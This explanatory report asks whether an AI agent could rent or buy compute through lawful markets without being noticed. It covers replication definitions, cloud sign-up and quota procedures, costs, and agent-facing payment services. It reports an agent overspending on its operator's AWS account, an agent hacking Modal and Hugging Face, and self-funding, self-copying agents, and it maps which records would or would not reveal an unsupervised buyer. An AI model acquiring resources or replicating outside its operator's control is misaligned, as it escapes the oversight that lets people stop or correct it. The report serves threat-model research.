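# Could an AI system acquire computing power through legitimate markets without being noticed?

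## What is being asked, and how computing power changes hands

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on computing power, or compute, which most of their users rent from companies with large data centres. The renter is normally a person or a firm, but in recent years developers have built AI agents from these models. Someone gives an agent tools and a goal, and the agent then takes many steps without a person approving each one. An agent with a browser and a means of payment can in principle order compute itself. The question is whether an agent could rent, buy or receive a large amount of compute through lawful channels without anyone recognising what it was doing.

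An agent's operator is whoever deploys it and is responsible for it, and much of the operator's control comes from supplying the machines it runs on. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that today's agents generally depend on compute and accounts that a human provides, so ending the process or revoking the credentials stops them. An agent that had bought its own compute would have somewhere else to run.

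### Compute, training and inference

Most AI computing happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time it answers a question or an agent takes a step.

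Researchers measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Sellers usually count in GPU-hours, one GPU for one hour, so ten GPUs for a hundred hours and a hundred GPUs for ten hours both come to 1,000. Because chips differ in performance, people often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same total performance.

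An agent needs computing power for inference as long as it runs, and so does every extra copy. Training a stronger successor would take far more. The agent's underlying model also limits what it can do with a rented machine. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can install it. If the model is closed, its weights stay on the developer's servers, so the agent can rent machines for other work but cannot install its own model on them unless the weights have leaked.

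### The 2023 definition

The idea of an agent that buys its own compute got its standard form in 2023 from METR, a testing organisation formerly known as ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described a cluster of abilities that they named "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

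- make money, whether by freelance work or by cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more compute
- install its weights and its scaffolding (the program that connects a model to its tools) on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another

An AI system with an income could buy compute to run more copies of itself. Kinniment and colleagues worried that once a system could earn money, buy compute and copy itself, nobody could put a firm bound on the risk from it, because they would have to consider what it might achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their earnings on further copies, faster hardware or training a successor.

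Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from the developer out of the definition, because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if a person had already leaked or stolen the weights. The definition therefore focuses mainly on what happens afterwards, when the system has to find money and machines in the outside world.

The agents of 2023 were far from able to do this. METR built four, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and gave them twelve tasks that it considered easier than actual replication. They completed only the easiest ones. The test also skipped much of the buying process. Because the agents often failed to open accounts with web services such as email providers, the researchers gave them working credentials for most tasks, including an AWS account for the task of installing a language model on a rented server. The 2023 results are therefore weak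 evidence about whether an agent could become a customer. Later tests do cover that step, and scores have risen steeply. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best model of early 2023 passed under 5% of a set of replication tests and two models of summer 2025 passed over 60%, though in simplified settings.

The concept later influenced company policy. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track. Some later definitions are narrower. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as the unsupervised deployment of a complete working copy on other machines, which doesn't require the model to earn money or buy compute. A model could pass such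 a test on machines the testers provided even if it couldn't rent one itself.

### What counts as a legitimate market

METR's definition covers both honest and dishonest income, but the question here is narrower because it concerns only legitimate markets. In these markets, owners knowingly offer their hardware, and users pay for it or accept it as a donation, on the owner's terms. Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their own data centres, are the familiar example. GPU marketplaces match owners of GPUs with renters for a fee, and volunteer grids use spare capacity that people donate. Cryptocurrency mining is also included because it is a lawful trade that has gathered very large amounts of hardware.

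Theft and hacking are outside the scope of this question and appear only for comparison. A single provider can handle both legitimate and illegitimate purchases. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), an article for software engineers, describes attackers who took access keys from a three-person agency's server and ran up $14,000 of AI model use in a day. The provider was selling an ordinary service at the ordinary price, but this was theft because the attackers used stolen keys. An agent that uses credentials its operator gave it is buying through the legitimate market, even if it spends more than the operator wanted.

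### An ordinary rental

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes each step of a rental. To open an account, an applicant gives an email address, a password, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, and says whether the account is personal or for a business. AWS sends a code to a telephone number, and the applicant may also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software from completing the form. Some accounts based in India need extra verification. The applicant also accepts a customer agreement, and so assures AWS that they can lawfully enter into contracts. Activation typically takes minutes but can take up to a day.

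A new customer may not be able to rent a GPU straight away. AWS limits how many virtual processors an account may run at one time in each region. In the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives a starting quota of five virtual processors for standard machines and zero for the P and G families, which AWS (2020) classes as general-purpose GPU machines and graphics machines. The quota grows with the account's usage, and the customer can also request an increase for each region. The request has a field for the use case, which is where a buyer comes closest to explaining what the machines are for. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* advises customers in some situations to use this field to name the machine types and specify whether they will run in parallel.

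Once the quota is in place, the customer starts a machine from a web page or has a program send the command. AWS charges by the second, with a minimum of one minute, until the customer stops the machine. According to AWS's *How are Amazon EC2 instance-hours billed?*, the charge depends on the machine's size, its operating system and its region. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the launch within minutes, but the billing console takes about 24 hours to show the cost.

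At the end of the month, AWS issues an invoice and charges the card. AWS's *Understanding your bill* describes billing pages that break the total down by service and by account. The invoice carries a business name and address, which the customer can correct online. AWS may bill sooner if it reasonably suspects fraud or doubts that the customer will pay.

### Four things somebody might notice

A person looking at that rental, whether at the provider, at a bank or in a government office, might notice any of four facts:

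- the sale: that compute changed hands, how much of it and when
- the legal buyer: which person or company is the customer
- the workload: what runs on the machines
- the lack of direction: that no person is directing the buyer

An ordinary transaction records the sale of computing power very well. The provider must meter every second of use to get paid, and it records the result in both the log and the invoice.

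AWS has less reliable records of who the legal buyer is. Its file contains whatever details the customer entered, plus evidence that the payment card works and that someone could read a code sent to the phone number. AWS has little commercial need for more, because it can bill the account holder without finding out who used the account. Its customer agreement makes the account holder responsible for everything that happens under the account, whether or not they authorised it and whether an employee, a contractor or another third party did it, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. Where know-your-customer rules apply, they would require a provider to establish more about the buyer than AWS's file contains.

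The record of a sale contains a machine type, a region, a running time and perhaps a line about the use case, but almost nothing about the workload itself. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. It also says it has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to hosts that use its Nitro design or to read the memory of machines rented on them. A more general AWS privacy page does allow staff remote access to customer data on request, to prevent fraud and abuse, or to comply with the law, so the restrictions are not equally strict for every service. A provider may also infer something about the workload from outside the machine, but that requires investigation beyond the sale itself.

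The transaction does not record whether a person is directing the buyer. A CAPTCHA, if there is one, tests for a human at sign-up. After that, providers expect commands from software, because companies routinely let programs start and stop machines as demand changes. An AI agent's command arrives in the same form as one from any other program with the same credentials.

An agent could hardly rent computing power from a provider like AWS without leaving a record of the sale. But it might still go unnoticed in the sense that many people could see that somebody had bought computing power without any of them connecting the purchase with an agent that nobody was directing.

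### Four kinds of buyer

How likely anyone is to make that connection depends on how the operator is involved. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes agents that people deliberately release to replicate from agents that replicate on their own initiative. Purchases need a finer distinction, because an agent can overspend on its own initiative while its operator is still around to see the bill.

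An overreaching agent exceeds the task its operator set. InfoQ reports that in May 2026, an agent with full access to its operator's AWS account rented five large servers to scan a small hobbyist network. The operator noticed a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 reached the card. AWS's records were all accurate, including the identity of the legal buyer. Until the charge appeared, the operator didn't know about the rentals, despite being the person best placed to find out.

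A self-funding agent is one that a person deliberately sets up to pay for itself. Qu and colleagues mark the point at which it no longer needs a sponsor with a break-even condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The right side is the cost of running it for that period: inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can still be easy to stop. While it runs on one host or depends on one account tied to somebody's identity, closing that host or account can disable it, however much money it has. It becomes persistent only if it copies itself and new copies start faster than others can shut them down, which Qu and colleagues write as $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$. In April 2026 they still saw little evidence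 that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

A self-funding agent may have an owner who follows its activity closely. Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developers or give them a cut of the earnings, because that is how the developers would profit. If they all share a single wallet, the developer can also restrain the agents by withdrawing the money.

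An agent running on its developer's machines might obtain compute elsewhere. The developer controls the hardware where the agent starts and can log what it does there, which no cloud provider can do for a stranger's model. The lawful way to obtain outside compute would be to buy it. In a known unlawful case, reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), an OpenAI agent broke into a test environment on the cloud platform Modal and from there attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a related danger, in which agents set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers. No check on customers could catch this, because there is no seller.

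The last kind of buyer is a model running with no operator. METR's definition allows for this, and Qu and colleagues place it at the top of their scale, where an agent funds itself, copies itself and revises its own methods. They call this "launch-and-detach" because no single person or organisation directs the agent any longer. Such a model fits badly into an agreement written for customers who can lawfully make contracts, and nobody is left to query the invoice. A self-funding agent that starts out with an owner can also become this kind of buyer. If the owner loses interest and abandons it while it keeps paying its bills, the provider's records don't change.

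## How much computing power an AI would need and what it costs

To run outside its operator's machines, an agent needs hardware that can hold at least one copy of its model. In late November 2026, renting a server big enough for the leading open-weight model cost roughly $63,000 a month. Training a large new model from scratch costs about $20 million or more.

### Fitting a model into memory

A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, so all of a model's parameters have to fit into the combined memory of the GPUs that run it. The space they take up is a simple product:

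$$\text{memory for the weights} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

The leading open-weight model of late 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46 points on its index of general ability in October, against 58 for the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

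Real files are a little larger. Kimi K3, released in July, comes in a 4-bit format, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB). Part of the excess is scaling factors, which the format stores alongside the 4-bit numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training (the later stage of training that refines an existing model), so it should need roughly the same hardware as K3.

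The model uses only some of those parameters at a time because it is a "mixture of experts", divided into many small sub-networks called experts. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, explains that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes in one step. About 104 billion parameters are therefore active at a time. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts.

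Data centres usually install GPUs in servers of eight. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, worked out which servers K3 fits:

- Eight B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, have 2,304 GB between them and leave about 743 GB free.
- Eight B200s, the slightly older version, have 1,536 GB and fall about 25 GB short.
- The H100, a 2022 chip with 80 GB, takes four servers, or 32 GPUs.

vLLM's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, similarly lists a minimum of eight GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own CPUs) and recommends several servers for production traffic.

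### The monthly rent

$$\text{monthly rent} = \text{number of GPUs} \times \text{price per GPU-hour} \times 730$$

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of a B300 at $10.85 per GPU-hour on 28 November. At that price, eight of them cost $86.80 an hour, or about $63,000 for a month of about 730 hours.

That figure could easily be off by a quarter. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month, on "spot" terms, which are cheaper because the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Using older chips saves nothing, since 32 H100s at $2.74 an hour each, a mid-October price, cost about $64,000 a month. Prices also change quickly. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported for a Korean news site that the trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month,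 because buyers who couldn't get enough of the newest chips were turning to old ones.

A weaker model is cheaper to house. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 runs on four B300s according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, which halves the rent.

### How many agents one server can run

One copy of the weights can serve many agents at once, but each agent also needs some memory of its own. The model keeps a working record of the text in each session so that it doesn't have to reprocess it all at every step, and this record grows as the session gets longer. The 743 GB left over on the B300 server holds these records.

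Published tests suggest a range of about ten to seventy agents. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) describes a test of K3 on a server with eight B300s. With the faster of two serving programs, the server handled ten simultaneous requests of 64,000 tokens each in 100.5 seconds. With 200,000 tokens each, the better time was 225.3 seconds. The testers used random text, which makes one of the usual methods for speeding up output ineffective, so real work should go faster.

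LMCache, a project that writes software for storing the working records, ran up to 70 agent sessions at once. It used eight AMD MI355X GPUs, which have as much memory as B300s, and set aside another 1.8 TB of memory for the records. The project reports that this setup works, but that doesn't mean the sessions ran at a comfortable speed.

Agents are well suited to sharing a server because they spend part of their time waiting for tools to finish, and most of what they read at each step is text they have already seen. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark built from the traffic of coding agents, reports that stored records cover more than 95% of what the agents read. Many more agents can share a server if they run on a smaller model. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with up to 1,024 agents at once.

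For K3, then, the rent works out at about $6,300 a month per agent if ten share the server and $900 if seventy do.

A single agent has little reason to rent a server, since it can pay by the token for a model that someone else runs. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that K3 can write up to 223.7 tokens a second for one user on eight GB300s. An agent that wrote at that speed nonstop for a month would produce about 580 million tokens and pay $5,800 for them, plus the cost of its input. Most agents would pay far less. However, the agent gets its own copy of the model only if it rents a server. If it pays by the token, the model stays on the seller's machines, and the seller processes every word the agent reads or writes.

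### Training a model

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the number that one GPU gets through in an hour gives the GPU-hours:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so they run below their peak speed. The fraction of peak speed they achieve in practice is called utilisation. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for a well-run job, it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and a server with eight of them does about 10²³ in a year. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, a small model from 2023, took slightly less than that.

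The table shows what four sizes of run would cost at two mid-October rates, both from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower rate comes from an index of transactions at specialist GPU clouds, and the higher is the median of 36 advertised offers from 34 providers.

| Total FLOP | H100 GPU-hours | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 70,000 | $190,000 | $250,000 |
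| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | $190 million | $250 million |

The last two rows are the sizes at which some AI laws begin to apply. Their costs include only the rent for one successful run on GPUs that share a fast network. Failed runs, preliminary experiments, data and staff would add to the cost, and training on machines scattered across the internet is less efficient.

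The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter model, Large 4, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs over roughly two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That is nearly 6 million GPU-hours. These chips are about two and a half times as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the run would have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Renting H100s to do that much computation would cost about $40 million at the H100 transaction price, though Mistral used its own data centres and didn't pay this rent.

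An agent seeking a better model might not have to train one from scratch. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by continuing to train K3, which raised the score on an internal test of long coding tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%. The company hasn't said how much compute this took, only that it was substantially more than K3's post-training. The cost of a useful improvement is therefore much less certain than the cost of training from scratch, and it could be far lower.

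### A small share of a very large stock

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of these were running by then. Epoch bases its sales figures on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, and counts only chips from the largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It converts other chips into H100s by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

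| H100s | Rent per month at $2.74 | Training FLOP in a year | Share of the 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $16,000 | 10²³ | 1 in 2 million |
| 800 | $1.6 million | 10²⁵ | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 | $20 million | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 1,600 |

The B300 server that holds K3 counts as about 20 H100-equivalents, or roughly one part in 800,000 of the world's stock. All these shares are probably too high by now, because the stock has been doubling about every seven months and at that pace would be close to 50 million H100-equivalents today.

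Even 10,000 GPUs would be undetectable in a worldwide total, because the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate is far larger than that. A customer using that many would not have to be a famous AI company. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which leaves most of the world's AI compute with other users. For example, Quilici and colleagues, who work for a research newsletter, run their benchmark continuously on more than 1,000 chips.

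However, the world stock overstates what a new customer could rent at short notice. Owners keep many of these chips for their own use or have promised them to large customers for years ahead, and the September price rise suggests that few were idle. An order for 10,000 GPUs would also be large for a single provider, at about $240 million a year, whereas eight GPUs are a routine order at any large provider.

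### Could an agent earn the rent?

To meet Qu and colleagues' break-even condition on the B300 server, an agent would have to earn about $63,000 a month, or $760,000 a year, before any other expenses. If seventy agents shared the server and all found work, each would have to earn only $1.24 an hour.

The most direct test of whether agents can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025. They collected 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as game development, architecture, video and data analysis, and the work a professional had delivered for each. The average project had paid about $630 and taken about 29 hours. Agents received the same brief and files as the professionals, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent,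 Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects had paid $1,720, out of about $144,000 for the whole set.

At that average fee, paying the server's monthly rent would take 100 accepted projects, about as many as 17 full-time freelancers would complete in a month. Seventy agents splitting the work would each need fewer than two accepted projects. At the 2025 success rate, agents would have had to attempt about 4,000 projects to get 100 accepted.

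To run a business, an agent has to find customers and set prices as well as do the work. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost and gave discounts, and the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. A second phase, reported that December, used newer models and stricter procedures, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared.

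Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, which would pay for the B300 server for less than four days. A single vending machine limits how much even a perfect manager could make, so the result is better evidence of how steadily a model can manage a business than of how much it could earn.

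All of these results come from models that newer ones have overtaken, so they don't show the limit of what agents can earn now. K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. It is harder to say how much of that ability turns into income. Benchmarks supply the task and grade the result, so they don't test whether an agent can win a freelance job, work out what the client really wants and get paid.

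An agent that buys tokens needs to earn far less. If one attempt at a freelance project uses 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, it costs $30 at Moonshot's prices. With an average fee of $630, the agent would break even if clients accepted about one attempt in twenty. Manus succeeded on one in forty, on projects that paid less than average. The true cost per attempt could be several times higher or lower, but on these assumptions a modest improvement on the 2025 success rate would cover the tokens. However, few clients would keep hiring a freelancer who failed nineteen times out of twenty.

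An agent could plausibly pay its own running costs well before it could pay for a server, and long before it could pay for a large training run. At $630 a project, it would need the fees from about 30,000 accepted projects to pay for 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone buying that much computing power almost certainly has a wealthy backer, such as a company or a rich individual.

An agent with access to someone else's money doesn't need an income. The $6,531.30 that the overreaching agent charged to its operator's AWS account would have paid for about three days' rental of the B300 server.

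## How a software agent opens an account and pays

Cloud providers sell to account holders, and an agent can't legally be one. As Qu and colleagues explain, legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent actor, so liability for what an agent does normally falls on its developer, deployer or operator. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the developers of a chatbot. Even *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes that agents become economically independent by trading through blockchains (the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies), starts from the premise that today's agents cannot own assets or enter binding agreements.

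A program can make a legally binding purchase. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract between the people or companies using them, even if no person reviewed the deal.

The customer is usually easy to identify. If an overreaching agent runs up a bill, its operator owes the money. When a self-funding agent buys computing power, the customer is the person who opened the account it uses. But a model with no operator has no customer to name truthfully, so it could open an ordinary account only by falsely presenting some person or firm as the buyer. That would be fraud, which takes the purchase outside the legitimate market.

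Qu and colleagues doubt that the threat of liability will stop people from launching such agents. It deters owners whom a court can identify and who stay in charge, but some builders may release an agent as an experiment and then abandon it. They discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, so that a court could fine an agent or require it to carry insurance. However, people could then use the agent to avoid liability themselves. Qu and colleagues therefore favour letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds while also holding liable the people who enable it or profit from it.

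### From sign-up to a sales contract

Signing up for a cloud account takes several steps, most of which involve no human at the provider. The table lists the steps in the order AWS uses.

| Step | What goes on record | Who holds the record | Is a person at the provider involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Name, address, email, telephone number, personal or business use | Provider | Not normally |
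| Terms of service | Acceptance of the customer agreement | Provider | No |
| Payment method | Card details, billing address, result of a small hold on the card | Provider and the card's bank | Not normally |
| Telephone check | The number, and the fact that somebody entered the code | Provider and telephone company | No |
| First quota | Maximum capacity for each type of machine | Provider | No |
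| Larger quota | Amount, region and stated use | Provider | Often, for large requests |
| Negotiated contract | The company, its signatory and what it has agreed to buy | Both parties | Yes |

AWS's *Module 1*, a tutorial for new customers, allows ten minutes for the whole sign-up. The card provides the best evidence of identity. AWS places a small hold on it, and the billing address must match the one on file at the bank. AWS therefore relies on the bank, which has its own legal duty to know who its customers are. Business and personal accounts can do the same things, but AWS asks for different billing information for each. AWS occasionally emails customers to request additional information, and it advises those whose activation has stalled to check for such emails.

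The starting quota for GPU machines can be zero. A customer would then have to request an increase to rent even one server with eight B200s, which counts as 192 virtual processors.

AWS doesn't publish how large a requested quota increase must be before an employee reads the request. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* says only that smaller increases are often approved automatically and that support staff may have to process larger ones by hand. Rebelo, a customer whose request for 3D modelling machines AWS had turned down, got much the same explanation on the company's question-and-answer site. Support can approve a request, refuse it or grant part of it, and an increase may take a couple of days. AWS also gives some new or little-used accounts less than the standard starting quota.

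Google Cloud sets a separate quota for each GPU model in each region, and new accounts also have a limit on their total number of GPUs worldwide. It offers no standard quota for its H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 machines. Customers get these either by committing to buy a minimum amount or on "preemptible" terms, which let Google take the machine back.

A new Google Cloud customer may have to deal with a person to get even a single small GPU. In *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer describes a request form that accepted no number except zero. The form gave the account's usage history as the reason and referred the customer to the sales team. In another thread, *Quota*, about the L4, also a modest chip, a reply says the sales team will respond within two to three business days.

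These examples suggest that an account's history matters as much as the size of the order. A new customer may need a salesperson's approval for one GPU, while a customer with a long record of use can expand considerably without talking to anyone. In November 2025, AWS made this easier by introducing a feature that raises quotas automatically as usage grows (AWS, 2025). AWS also lets customers write programs that request increases, but its guidance includes a warning to test them carefully in case of "a growth feedback loop", in which the program keeps requesting more capacity without anyone deciding that it should.

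A salesperson would almost certainly handle a very large order. The 10,000 GPUs considered earlier, for example, would need a quota of about 240,000 virtual processors and cost about $240 million a year. The seller would want to know whether the buyer could pay, so negotiation produces a much better record of the legal buyer than a sign-up form does.

### Sellers begin to invite agents

Until recently, an agent that wanted to open an account had to work through forms designed for people. Some sellers have now built a separate entrance. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and programs, announced that agents could open accounts, start paid subscriptions and register domain names. It designed the procedure with Stripe, a payments company. A person first signs in to Stripe and gives the agent a task, and the rest happens in three stages:

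- Discovery: the agent requests a catalogue of services and picks what it needs.
- Authorisation: Stripe vouches for the identity of the signed-in person. Cloudflare opens an account for that person, or asks them to grant access to one they already have, and sends back credentials that the agent can use.
- Payment: Stripe sends Cloudflare a token with which to bill the customer. The agent never receives the card number.

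The user must accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and the agent asks them to add a payment method if Stripe doesn't have one. No other human step is necessary. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider, though the user can raise the limit. $100 would pay for about 70 minutes on the eight-GPU B300 server that holds Kimi K3. A similar limit would soon have stopped the agent that rented five AWS servers without its operator's knowledge.

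In its full blog post, Cloudflare describes agents as acting on behalf of their users, although the blog's index page announced that agents could now "be Cloudflare customers". The user accepts the terms and pays, and Stripe and Cloudflare both have that user on record. Cloudflare also invites other platforms with signed-in users to take Stripe's role. In those cases, how much Cloudflare knows about the customer will depend on how well each platform knows its own users.

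Other products are for renting GPUs in particular. Hyperbolic, which rents out GPUs belonging to many different owners, offers a software kit called AgentKit that lets an agent do the following:

1. estimate how much GPU memory and speed a job needs
2. retrieve a list of available machines and compare them
3. buy credits with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that keeps a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar
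4. rent a machine with the credits and log in to it

Hyperbolic advertises that all of this happens without human intervention, and suggests that agents could use the machines to train themselves or to run groups of other agents. These are a seller's claims about what its product can do, and Hyperbolic gives no figures for how many agents have rented anything. Somebody also has to set up the agent. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, the kit uses an API key, a code that identifies an account to the seller's computers, so the customer on record is the person or company that holds the account.

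The GPU company io.net launched a comparable service, Agent Compute, in March 2026. The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026) reprints the company's press release, which advertises more than 10,000 GPUs in over 130 countries. An agent can find the cheapest suitable GPU, start it, run a job and shut it down again. The main selling point is that small teams avoid the contracts and procurement of an enterprise cloud account, where a buyer would otherwise meet a salesperson. io.net describes the customers as developers, who can limit their agents' spending and use of resources. When io.net announced the service, it was still in early access, and the whole network had only about as many GPUs as the 10,000-GPU order.

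All three companies have removed work that a person used to do, but they still expect a person to be involved. Their services also make agents less conspicuous to sellers. A purchase by software looks odd on a form meant for humans, but sellers expect it on a service built for agents. The seller knows that the buyer is a program and has little reason to ask whether anyone is supervising it.

### Paying without an account

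An agent can also pay for some services one request at a time. The best-known standard for this is x402, named after code 402 in HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use to communicate. The code means "Payment Required", and hardly anyone used it for thirty years. According to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, an agent requests something from a server, which responds with code 402, a price, a currency and a payment address. The agent pays, typically in a stablecoin, and gets what it requested.

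The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started x402, which now belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects. Cloudflare and Coinbase set up a foundation to promote it. According to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, agents built with Cloudflare's tools can pay with x402, and Cloudflare runs a public demonstration with play money.

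The buyer needs only a wallet, a cryptographic key that controls money on a blockchain, and not an account with the seller. Qu and colleagues stress that whoever has the key controls the funds, whereas a bank account belongs to somebody whose identity the bank has checked. They expect independent agents to depend on cryptocurrency for this reason, and report that some sellers of AI model access and cloud computing already accept it.

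Unlike a card payment, a payment of this kind is recorded on a blockchain, where anyone can read the amount, the time and the two addresses. This makes the sale more public than an AWS invoice, but the buyer appears only as an address. The seller may not know who set up and funded the wallet behind it.

In practice many agents will use a wallet supplied by a company, and that company has a customer on record. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers wallets for agents with adjustable spending controls and built-in compliance rules. In July 2026 it opened a marketplace of x402 services, and it screens every seller listed there against sanctions lists (Circle, 2026). Cloudflare has announced wallets that let an administrator cap what agents can spend. An agent that reaches its cap has to wait until the administrator raises it or approves a one-off payment. The administrator is therefore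 the person on record and is likely to notice unusual spending.

The company that provides such a wallet knows who the customer is, but the seller may not. Several groups are working on identity credentials that would let an agent show a seller who its operator is.

### Agents that must pay for their own hosting

A few developers have gone further and made an agent's survival depend on its income. The clearest example is Automaton, part of a project called Conway, which attracted attention in February 2026. Its creator, who uses the pseudonym Sigil, describes an automaton as an agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. The agent pays for the computer it runs on and, according to the project's description, "stops existing" if it cannot pay.

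Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains the appeal. Capable agents are expensive to run, and Conway would move the cost from the owner to the agent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that such agents currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that more powerful ones would increase the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity (ForkLog, 2026).

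People are involved in both creating and hosting these agents, despite the talk of sovereignty. The setup asks for the creator's wallet address, although that does not by itself give a name. The agents run on Conway Cloud, and Sigil has written of buying more physical servers for it. Sigil therefore knows that agents run there, so even a well-funded one is not hidden, and whoever controls the servers can shut it down.

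There is also little sign that agents like this earn enough to support themselves. Qu and colleagues point to forerunners such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents compete and reproduce. They found that most of these projects have a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", joke cryptocurrencies whose price depends on attention. Relying on one source makes them vulnerable to changes in a platform's rules.

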